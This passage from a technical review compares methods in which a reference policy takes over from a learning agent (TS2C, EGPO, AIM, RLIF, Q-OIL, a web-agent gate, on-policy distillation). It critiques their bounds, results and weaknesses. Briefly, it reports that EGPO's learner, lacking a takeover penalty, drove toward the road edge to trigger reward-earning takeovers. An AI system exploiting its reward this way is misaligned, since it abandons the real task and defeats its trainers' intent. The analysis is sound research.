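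The action-based rule stops the harmless manoeuvre, but it lets the second learner continue despite a one-in-ten chance of leaving the road, because that learner usually acts like the reference. The value-based rule leads to the better choice in both cases.

Xue and colleagues explain that the value-based rule permits overtaking because overtaking has a high return, but Q is the expected return if the reference drives after the learner's first action. This reference would probably drop back behind the slow car, and pulling out gets 49.5 because the reference could undo it with little loss of return. The rule therefore tests whether the reference could recover from the learner's action. This is a sensible safety test, but it can interrupt a good manoeuvre halfway. If the reference handles the middle of an overtake badly, Q is low there, and the rule gives control to the reference despite its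 poor driving in that situation.

### What the return bounds cover

Write J for a policy's expected return from the start of a run. The mixed policy is the combination that drives during training, with the learner in some states and the reference in others. Leaving out a factor discussed below, the bounds are

Action-based rule: |J(mixed) − J(reference)| ≤ R√(2K) / (1 − γ)²

Value-based rule: J(mixed) ≥ J(reference) − ε / (1 − γ)

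R is the largest possible reward per step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later reward counts. Under the action-based rule, the reference takes over when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, exceeds K.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights over all future steps, and it acts as an effective run length. With γ = 0.99, it is 100. Under the value-based rule, each action by the learner loses at most ε, including its later consequences, so the total loss is at most 100ε. The action-based rule limits only how different the actions are. One different action can affect every later reward, so the loss it causes can grow with the run length, and such actions can occur throughout the run. The factor is therefore squared, which gives 10,000.

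The improvement from 10,000 to 100 comes partly from the choice of units, because ε is already measured in return. If a developer tolerates losing 1% of the highest possible return at each step, ε has to grow in proportion to the run length, which brings the second factor back.

The action-based bound limits the mixed policy's return from above as well as below. Xue and colleagues take the upper limit as evidence that a weak reference limits the policy's performance, but it is too loose to show this. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can have a return above 100, yet with the thresholds in the example the bound allows the mixed policy's return to exceed the reference's by about 11,000. The overtaking example is better evidence for their claim than the theorem is.

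The printed theorems also need some corrections. The action-based theorem uses the reference's return where it should use the mixed policy's, and it reverses the sign of the reference's entropy (a measure of how random its actions are). With the right sign, K is −τ minus the entropy, so at a fixed threshold a more random reference leaves less room for disagreement, whereas the paper concludes the opposite. Both theorems multiply the gap by 1 − β, where β is an intervention rate that gives more weight to states where the policies differ more. The proof of the value-based bound supports this factor only if β is the unweighted share of steps with an intervention, and the appendix safely restates the bound without the factor.

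Neither bound applies to the final learner driving alone. The value-based rule has no upper limit, so the learner can surpass the reference, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. The lower limit also falls when the reference's return falls, so the paper's abstract is too strong when it describes the safety guarantee as unaffected by the reference's performance.

The appendix does have a bound for the learner itself:

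J(best) − J(learner) ≤ |J(best) − J(mixed)| + βRd / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, summed over actions. When takeovers are rare, β is small and the learner's solo driving resembles the driving it trained on. But even with β = 0.05, d = 0.1, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 50, half of the highest possible return. The bound also takes the quality of the mixed policy as given, so it doesn't show that training will find a good one.

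### Ten estimates of the return

In practice the true Q is unknown, so TS2C has to estimate it. The reference first drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, which produces examples of mistakes and recoveries. Ten networks with different starting weights then learn Q from this data. The reference takes control if either of these holds:

1. The networks' average estimate of the loss of return is above 1.2.
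2. The variance of their estimates for the learner's actions is above 2.5.

Suppose five networks estimate the learner's return at 47 and five at 51. The average of 49 is close enough to V, but the variance of 4 is too high, so the reference takes over. This variance resembles EnsembleDAgger's doubt, except that the networks predict returns instead of actions. Two equally good ways round an obstacle would produce a high variance in actions but not necessarily in returns.

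The learner trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from steps taken by any policy. TS2C stores every step and its reward, whichever policy acted, so the gate controls only which policy drives. The learner does not treat the reference's actions as labels to copy. TS2C keeps the reference's mistakes in the data, so if the reference brakes for no reason, the learner trains on both that action and the low reward that followed. TS2C also subtracts 1 from the reward on the step before each takeover, which gives the learner a reason to avoid takeovers.

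This design saves no queries, because the gate needs the reference's proposed actions at every step. That holds even though Xue and colleagues set the thresholds so that the reference drove less than 5% of the time. A program or a trained network can supply actions at every step, but a person couldn't.

### EGPO, Importance Advising and the tests

The main alternative is EGPO, from *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021). Its reference takes control when it gives the learner's action too low a probability. EGPO also learns from rewards, but it adds a training term that raises the estimated value of the reference's actions and lowers that of the learner's. In the original test, the reference completed 86% of drives on unseen roads and EGPO's learner 85%, compared with 66% for DAgger and 57% for cloning. However, EGPO assumes a competent reference.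 When Peng and colleagues used references that completed only 60% or 30% of their drives, the learners had lower returns and training became more dangerous.

They also found that a reward can encourage a learner to depend on its reference. Without a penalty for takeovers, the learner had a success rate of zero when driving alone. It drove straight at the edge of the road because the reference kept taking over and earning reward.

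The other baseline, Importance Advising, hands control to the reference in states where the choice of action matters most. Xue and colleagues' version samples several actions from the reference and intervenes if their highest and lowest estimated returns are far apart. This test doesn't take the learner's own action into account, so the reference would take over even if the learner already acts well in such a state.

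Most of the tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that can generate new roads, with 100 scenes for training and 50 held-out scenes for testing. The references were high-, medium- and low-performing versions of one policy, saved at different stages of training. Each method ran with four random seeds. TS2C's learner reached about the same reward with all three references within 200,000 steps, while the medium and low references clearly limited EGPO and Importance Advising. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures during training. The paper plots these results as curves without listing final scores, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

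EGPO and TS2C differ in more than their gates, since only EGPO's training directly favours the reference's actions. Replacing TS2C's gate with an action-based rule is a better test of the gate, and this version performed poorly. This supports the argument that comparing actions limits the learner. Removing the takeover penalty or the ensemble also hurt performance, whereas changing the variance threshold made little difference.

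Comparing actions has another weakness, which appeared when references were trained by different algorithms. EGPO did very badly with a reference trained by SAC. That reference acted less randomly, so it gave most of the learner's actions a low probability and took over too often. TS2C's learner still surpassed this reference, as well as references trained by another reinforcement learning algorithm and by cloning.

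TS2C beat SAC trained without a reference policy on all three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. EGPO did poorly on Hopper and Walker but had the best result of any method on Pendulum. Xue and colleagues point out that an action in Pendulum is a single number and that the imperfect reference needed only small adjustments. When the best action is close to the reference's, a rule that intervenes when the two policies' actions differ rarely blocks it and keeps the learner's search in a useful range. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable trigger for intervention when the reference is nearly right everywhere.

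### The cost of needing a reward

TS2C isn't pure imitation learning, because its value networks and its learner need a reward at every step. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work without a reward. A faulty reward would also introduce errors, like a poorly chosen safety score in MEGA-DAgger. For example, if the reward counts speed but not the distance to the car in front, the gate will let the learner tailgate until it crashes.

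A developer who has a reward could also train by reinforcement learning alone. With a medium-quality reference, TS2C learned faster than reinforcement learning alone and had fewer accidents during training, so the reference helps even when the learner ends up outperforming it.

A measure of danger is sometimes easier to write than a full reward. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, base takeovers on a safety cost that rises when the car is too close to another vehicle for its speed. The takeover rule becomes more lenient as the learner's recent driving becomes safer. This rule avoids unnecessary takeovers when a manoeuvre is safe but unusual, although the learner still needs a task reward for training.

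### AIM: a value function without a reward

Cai and colleagues' AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) outperformed ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger in a driving simulator, and it needs no task reward. It trains a proxy value function to estimate how likely a supervisor is to intervene. In each state where the reference has acted, the target for the reference's action is −1. The target for the learner's current action is +1 if its squared difference from the reference's action exceeds a limit. Another training term passes scores back to earlier states, so the gate can react before a large disagreement occurs.

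The supervisor watches the first two runs and corrects the learner. After that, the learner requests help whenever its score is above the 95th percentile of scores for the states it has visited while in control. The learner regains control when the squared difference between its action and the supervisor's falls to the average over the recorded reference data. It trains by ordinary imitation on the actions recorded during interventions.

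| Task and method | Reference's steps | All training steps | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| Driving, ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| Driving, AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |
| Grid rooms, EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 5,600 | 38% |
| Grid rooms, ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 7,400 | 42% |
| Grid rooms, AIM | 400 | 4,400 | 63% |

The second task was to find a way through several rooms and open the doors. AIM reduced the reference's work there by 80% and still produced the best learner. In the driving test, it produced a better learner for almost the same effort. Removing the term that passes scores back in time lowered its success rate from 82% to 57%, so looking ahead seems to matter a great deal.

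Cai and colleagues report that requests become less frequent as the learner improves. On a simple test road, AIM's learner needed no help after 4,000 steps. This is surprising because AIM's threshold is a percentile, so 5% of the stored states are always above it. A likely explanation is that difficult states stored from earlier runs keep the threshold high, so a learner that now avoids such states can stay below it.

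AIM treats its reference's actions as always correct. Its stand-in value function predicts disagreement, taking some account of later steps, so like SafeDAgger's classifier it can select states where the reference is systematically wrong. If the reference cuts a bend that the learner takes properly, the reference's action gets −1 and the learner's gets +1. AIM also learned when to intervene from simulated supervisors, which were trained networks that stepped in when their action differed too much from the learner's. The experiments therefore don't show that AIM can learn when a real person would step in.

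### RLIF: learning from when a supervisor steps in

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that it's often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Even if a supervisor takes over too late to demonstrate good driving, the takeover shows that something went wrong.

RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step before each intervention and 0 to every other step. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the learner to cause fewer interventions. RLIF needs no task reward and doesn't assume the supervisor's actions are good, but it assumes the supervisor tends to step in when the learner acts badly.

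In the simulations, a separate value function decided when to intervene, while a policy of varying quality supplied the corrections. This models a supervisor with good judgement and poor control. The supervisor stepped in with 95% probability if the correction was better than the learner's action by a set margin, and with 5% probability otherwise. These are the results with the weakest reference on each task. A score of 100 is roughly the level of a strong policy, except that the pen scores are success rates in percent:

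| Task | Reference | Cloning | DAgger | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random timing | RLIF, informed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 54 | 9 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walker2D | about 20 | 44 | 12 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 65 | 20 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

The DAgger and HG-DAgger columns are close to a direct test of selecting states by observed disagreement with a bad reference. In these runs, the reference intervened when its action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold. All the interactive methods started from good demonstrations, and cloning presumably used the same ones. If so, the learners would have done much better without the weak reference's corrections.

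RLIF avoided that damage, but it also benefited from the good demonstrations. These had a reward of 0 throughout, so any learner that stayed close to them would avoid the penalties. This may explain why RLIF reached 75 on Hopper even with random interventions, which contained no information about mistakes.

Another limitation is that the simulated supervisor compared the learner's action with the weak reference's, so a learner that copied the weak reference exactly would trigger only the 5% of random interventions. The reward would then not train it to improve. A real supervisor who saw the task fail could still intervene.

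Good timing turned out to be essential. With the weakest reference on Walker2D, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 when the value function came from a mediocre policy, and to 34 when it came from a very poor one. The theory has the same dependence. If δ is the supervisor's margin and e is the larger of the learner's disagreement rates with the two policies below, then

RLIF's shortfall ≤ min(judge's shortfall, reference's shortfall) + δe/(1 − γ)

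Each shortfall is the gap to the best possible return, and the judge is the policy behind the value function. DAgger's bound uses the reference's shortfall instead of the minimum. If the best return is 100, the judge's policy earns 90 and the reference earns 20, the first term is 10 for RLIF and 80 for DAgger. A smaller bound doesn't prove that RLIF will do better, but it shows that a gain could come from a judge whose policy earns a higher return than the reference.

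Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned to insert a tightly fitting peg in about 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials.

### How real people's timing affects these methods

*Q-OIL*'s finding that people step in when progress stalls casts doubt on RLIF's assumption about timing. The quality of the learner's latest action poorly predicted when the study's eight supervisors would intervene. RLIF puts its whole penalty on the last step before the takeover, although the mistake may have come much earlier. Reinforcement learning can carry the penalty back to earlier actions, but this takes more data.

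In a test with four people and two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. HG-DAgger learned something from the same kind of supervision, although RLIF had outperformed it in RLIF's own simulations. The small step budgets may have contributed to the failure, and RLIF had previously worked with a real operator. Still, the result suggests that tests with simulated supervisors overstated how well RLIF works.

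The eight supervisors' corrections led to routes about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for full demonstrations, according to estimates from a strong trained policy. About 30% of the interventions left the robot further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

*Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as hints about where to explore. Its learner gets a task reward, plus a small bonus for steps in which the person acted. A single value function would spread this bonus back to the states before the takeover, rewarding the learner for getting into situations that prompt one, much as happened with EGPO's learner without a penalty. To prevent this, *Q-OIL* estimates all future rewards with a second value function that excludes the bonus. In tests with simulated supervisors of different quality,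 HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrections were perfect, but *Q-OIL*'s method did best as the corrections got worse.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents SiLRI, a method that varies by state how closely the learner imitates people. SiLRI estimates the mean and standard deviation of people's actions in each state and aims to keep the learner's action within a fixed number of standard deviations of the mean. A task reward guides the learner's choice within that range. On real robots, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time taken by a leading reinforcement learning method that also uses human interventions.

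SiLRI handles hesitant or noisy supervisors sensibly, but it treats consistency as a sign of quality. Suppose one group of operators grips a cup in many different ways, and another always grips it slightly too high. The first group's actions have a large standard deviation, so the learner can search for a better grip. The second group's actions have a small one, so SiLRI keeps the learner close to the faulty grip even if the reward favours a lower one.

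## Web agents: asking only when the teacher can help, and keeping only some turns

TS2C needs a reward at every step to estimate whether its reference would do better than the learner. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler evidence, the reference's past successes and failures on similar tasks. Its learner is a web agent, a language model that carries out tasks in a browser. When the learner fails a task, a gate estimates how likely the reference is to complete it, and requests a demonstration only if that likelihood is high enough. A second rule then picks a few turns of the demonstration to train on.

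### One attempt at each task

The learner is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. The reference is GPT-4o, a paid OpenAI model from 2024. Both receive a text outline of the web page and choose one action per turn, such as clicking a button or filling in a box. Tasks arrive in a fixed order, and only the learner's first attempt at each one counts.

After the learner fails a task, the reference can attempt it from the beginning. One query therefore produces a whole demonstration, whereas SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger decide in each state whether to query. The demonstration follows the reference's path, as in behaviour cloning, so it doesn't show how to recover from the page where the learner got stuck.

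An automatic check determines whether each attempt succeeded, and the method uses it to keep the reference's failed demonstrations out of the training data. The gate only saves the effort of generating them.

Zhang and colleagues want as many first-attempt successes as possible within two budgets, one for calls to the reference and one for the learner's training. The gate and the turn selection reduce how much of these budgets their algorithm uses, but the algorithm has no step that stops it when a budget runs out.

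### A gate based on the reference's record

After each query, the method stores the task's name and goal together with a result y, which is 1 if the reference produced a usable demonstration and 0 if it didn't. An embedding model converts the name and goal into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together. When the learner fails a new task, the gate finds the ten nearest entries and estimates the reference's chance of success:

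p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / 0.16)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the new task and entry i, so closer entries count for more. The gate queries the reference in two cases:

1. The record is empty, or the weights add up to less than 0.5.
2. The estimate p is at least 0.35 on the first benchmark below, or 0.30 on the second.

Otherwise the learner moves on to the next task without training.

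One of the failed tasks was to enter an item that starts with "Gua" and ends with "uam". Suppose the record holds these three entries when the learner fails it:

| Earlier task | Distance | Weight | Reference succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar word puzzle | 0.05 | 0.73 | No |
| Choosing an item from a menu | 0.10 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Filling in a form | 0.20 | 0.29 | Yes |

The weights add up to 1.55 and the two successes account for 0.82 of that, so p is 0.53 and the gate queries the reference.

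### Which turns the learner trains on

In the real experiment, GPT-4o completed this task in four turns. The method keeps at most three turns from each attempt on this benchmark and four on the other. From the demonstration, it keeps the turns that the learner considers least likely. The scores here run from 0 for the most likely turn to 1 for the least likely:

| GPT-4o's turn | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
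| Type "Gua" | 0.702 | Yes |
| Choose "Guam" from the menu | 0.065 | Yes |
| Change the entry to "Guaguam" | 1.000 | Yes |
| Click Submit | 0.000 | No |

The method keeps the turns in the learner's failed attempt that the learner gives the highest probability, because the learner is most likely to repeat those. It kept three of the attempt's ten turns: two premature clicks on Submit and the malformed entry "Guamau".

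Zhang and colleagues present this as a case where selecting turns this way identifies a skill the learner lacks, but "Guam" already starts with "Gua" and ends with "uam", so GPT-4o didn't need to change it. The strangest turn in the demonstration received the highest score. Choosing the turns to which the learner assigns the lowest probability selects by observed disagreement, so it can favour a reference's mistakes. The automatic check can't catch this mistake because the attempt as a whole succeeded.

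Zhang and colleagues cite Mindermann and colleagues to support training on unlikely turns, but Mindermann and colleagues found that selecting high-loss examples failed when labels were noisy.

Failed attempts also contain reasonable actions. In a search task on the second benchmark, both models typed "New Orleans" into a search box. The method kept GPT-4o's turn as a good example and the learner's as a bad one. The learner was by then in the wrong section of the site. In the "Guam" task, the kept turns include two bad clicks on Submit but not the good one, so that pair gives the learner no good example of submitting a finished form.

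### The update

The learner trains on the pair before the next task arrives. Let G be its average log-probability for the kept turns of the demonstration, and F the same average for the failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues tried two standard training losses, SimPO and DPO:

SimPO: −ln σ(2(G − F) − 0.5)

DPO: −ln σ(0.1[(G − G₀) − (F − F₀)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and G₀ and F₀ come from a frozen copy of the learner made before the update. Both losses fall as the demonstration becomes more likely relative to the failure. If G is −2 and F is −1, the SimPO loss is 2.58. If training swaps the two values, the loss drops to 0.20.

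The method uses each pair for only one update. This limits the harm from a bad turn, compared with a bad label in DAgger, but it also limits the benefit of a good turn.

### What the savings cost

The first benchmark, MiniWoB, consisted of 125 short tasks such as filling in forms and handling email. The second was a series of 150 longer tasks from the benchmark that Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built from imitations of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Compute is in units of 10¹⁵ operations, and the trained learners' results are averages over runs:

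| Method | MiniWoB: successes | Calls | Compute | TimeWarp: successes | Calls | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without training | 30 | – | – | 14 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 84 | – | – | 73 | – | – |
| Imitating demonstrations only | 29 | 95 | 6.2 | 17 | 128 | 22.8 |
| DPO, full attempts | 37.5 | 87 | 16.7 | 41 | 105 | 60.3 |
| DPO with gate | 38 | 70.5 | 14.4 | 39.5 | 82 | 59.0 |
| DPO with gate and turn selection | 40.5 | 65 | 8.5 | 39 | 76.5 | 20.4 |
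| SimPO, full attempts | 44.5 | 76.5 | 10.9 | 50 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| SimPO with gate | 42 | 55.5 | 8.9 | 46 | 73 | 38.2 |
| SimPO with gate and turn selection | 40.5 | 63.5 | 5.9 | 46 | 77 | 19.9 |

On average, the full method used 22.6% fewer calls and 52.1% less compute than training on full attempts. Its success was lower in three of the four comparisons, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable. With SimPO, the stronger of the two losses, the method completed four fewer tasks on each benchmark. On MiniWoB, it saved 13 calls in return, or about three per lost success, which is a poor trade unless avoiding three calls matters more than completing a task.

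Ordinary imitation barely helped, even though every demonstration had passed the check. Much of the useful signal seems to come from contrasting the demonstrations with the learner's failures.

In a replay of one TimeWarp run, the learner had failed 111 tasks, and the reference could supply a usable demonstration for 40 of them. The gate made 85 calls and obtained 35 demonstrations, while 85 random calls would have produced about 31. Its success rate per call was 41%, compared with 36% for calling on all 111 tasks. The gate also beat random choice at four nearby thresholds, by 2.5 to 5.9 demonstrations. The gain is consistent but small, and 50 of the 85 calls still failed. A stronger reference would fail less often, so the gate would have even fewer failed calls to prevent.

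Turn selection saves compute, but the experiments don't show that the scores used to choose turns matter. With DPO and the gate on MiniWoB, shortening only the failed attempts cut compute by 36%, and shortening only the demonstrations cut it by 8%. GPT-4o's demonstrations there average about three turns, so a limit of three removes little. Successes ranged from 37 to 40 across the versions, too narrow a range to rank them. Zhang and colleagues argue from two examples that a simple rule, such as keeping the latest turns, could not match selection by score, but they tested neither such a rule nor a random choice of turns.

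### A short record or a changed site

The gate starts out permissive, because it always allows a query when the record is empty or contains no similar task. But one failed attempt can be enough to block a query. If the record held only the first entry in the "Guam" example, the total weight would be 0.73, which is enough to skip the exploration rule, and p would be 0. The gate would then block the query even if GPT-4o would have succeeded on a second try.

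A wrong refusal is also hard to correct, because skipped tasks add nothing to the record. LEAQI and ASkDAgger address this one-sided feedback with random checks, but the web-agent gate makes none, so similar tasks stay blocked until a success on some related task raises the estimate.

The same weakness matters when a site changes. The record stores the task's name and goal but not the page layout, and old entries never lose weight. If a redesign makes a task harder for the reference, the gate keeps calling it until enough new failures accumulate. If the task becomes easier, the gate may never detect the change.

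Training on an old version of a website can also make a model worse at using a newer one. Ishmam and Marino built six versions of each site, modelled on different eras of web design. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on demonstrations from the oldest version, and it completed 23.0% of tasks on that version but 9.7% on the fifth. Before this training, it completed 18.8% on the fifth. Training on five versions together gave completion rates of about 30% to 32% on all six, including the one left out. Zhang and colleagues do not report their results by site version, so their experiment does not show how well the gate handles a redesign.

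### Unreliable advice in distillation

In on-policy distillation, the reference has to score the learner's text even after that text has gone wrong. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how this affects the reference by taking 85 wrong answers to problems it usually solved and having it finish each one from different points. As the learner's part grew longer, the share of correct endings fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that repeated the learner's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. However, when the reference was asked to find errors in the same text, its precision stayed about the same.

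Several methods therefore train on only some tokens or turns, but it is hard to tell which tokens or turns to trust. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, found that measures of the reference's uncertainty barely predicted where its suggestions would mislead the learner, scoring at most 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Position in the answer scored 0.83, with early tokens less reliable, but this figure rests on only eight unreliable cases. *O²PD* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about position and trains only on the first 20% of each answer. The two studies use different tests of reliability, and the first gave its reference the correct answer, so neither rule is likely to hold everywhere.

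Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, tested whether a reference's actions help learners that act over many turns in simulated environments, including science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). From the same state, the learner continued once after its own action and once after the reference's. Among the 20% of turns where the learner and reference disagreed most, the reference's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. In another 20.6% of these turns, the reference could usually finish the task after its own action but the learner rarely could, so the action was of little use to the learner.

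Their method, OG-OPD, first gives less weight to turns where the disagreement is larger than at the start of the attempt. It then picks a turn with a large, sudden disagreement and runs the two continuations. If the learner succeeds only after the reference's action, that turn gets extra weight. These are the success rates of a learner with 1.7 billion parameters and a reference with 32 billion, averaged over three training runs:

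| Training rule | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 13.0% | 28.0% |
| Less weight on large disagreements | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus extra weight on the chosen turn without a test | 14.9% | 35.0% |
| The same, plus the test on a random turn | 15.1% | 37.7% |
| Full OG-OPD | 16.6% | 45.7% |

On WebShop, the full method nearly reached the reference's 48.0%. This result is the strongest evidence here that selecting turns can help, because the comparisons separate the effect of the outcome test from the effect of the choice of turn. On ScienceWorld, distrusting the reference wherever it disagreed strongly seriously hurt performance. OG-OPD takes 42% to 48% more training time per step than standard distillation, and it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state and report success.

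Other results are more mixed. *UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced one learner action per attempt at a simulated household task. Success rose from about 14% to 26% when the replaced action was one to which the reference gave a low probability, and to 16% when the turn was chosen at random. The reference still has to score every action, so this method improves the timing of help but doesn't save queries. *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the reference to identify turns that needed correction and gave less weight to corrections in which the reference had low confidence. On unfamiliar household tasks, success rose from 61.9% to 70.2% with one reference but fell from 74.9% to 73.9% with a larger one. With the larger reference, success rose to 79.1% when turns were selected without the confidence weighting.

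### A case where filtering made no difference

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked the reference's signal on the final-answer tokens in maths problems. They counted the signal as wrong if it discouraged a correct answer or encouraged an incorrect one. It was wrong in 30.6% of cases with a 4-billion-parameter reference and in 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one. The largest reference discouraged nearly all of the learner's answers, whether correct or incorrect.

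They then trained three versions of a learner, one on all of its attempts, one on only those with wrong signals, and one on only those without. All three reached similar accuracy after a similar number of steps, so removing the bad signals brought no visible benefit.

In a further test, Ding and Zhang dropped the reference and gave a fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens that the learner had considered least likely. This worked about as well as standard distillation. A version with larger penalties where the learner was more uncertain scored 48.9% on a competition maths test, compared with 32.1% for distillation. Much of the usual gain may therefore come from discouraging the learner's unlikely choices, which doesn't depend on the reference being right.

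An important limit of the filtering test is that Ding and Zhang judged each attempt by its final answer, a tiny part of a long solution, so an attempt with a wrong signal at the end may have had good signals everywhere else. The reference may also still have had something to teach. In the token-replacement experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues raised a learner's accuracy to 74.5%, nearly the reference's own level, by substituting the reference's choice at about 90% of the places where the two disagreed. When they trained learners by distillation instead, agreement with the reference could keep rising while accuracy stalled or fell.
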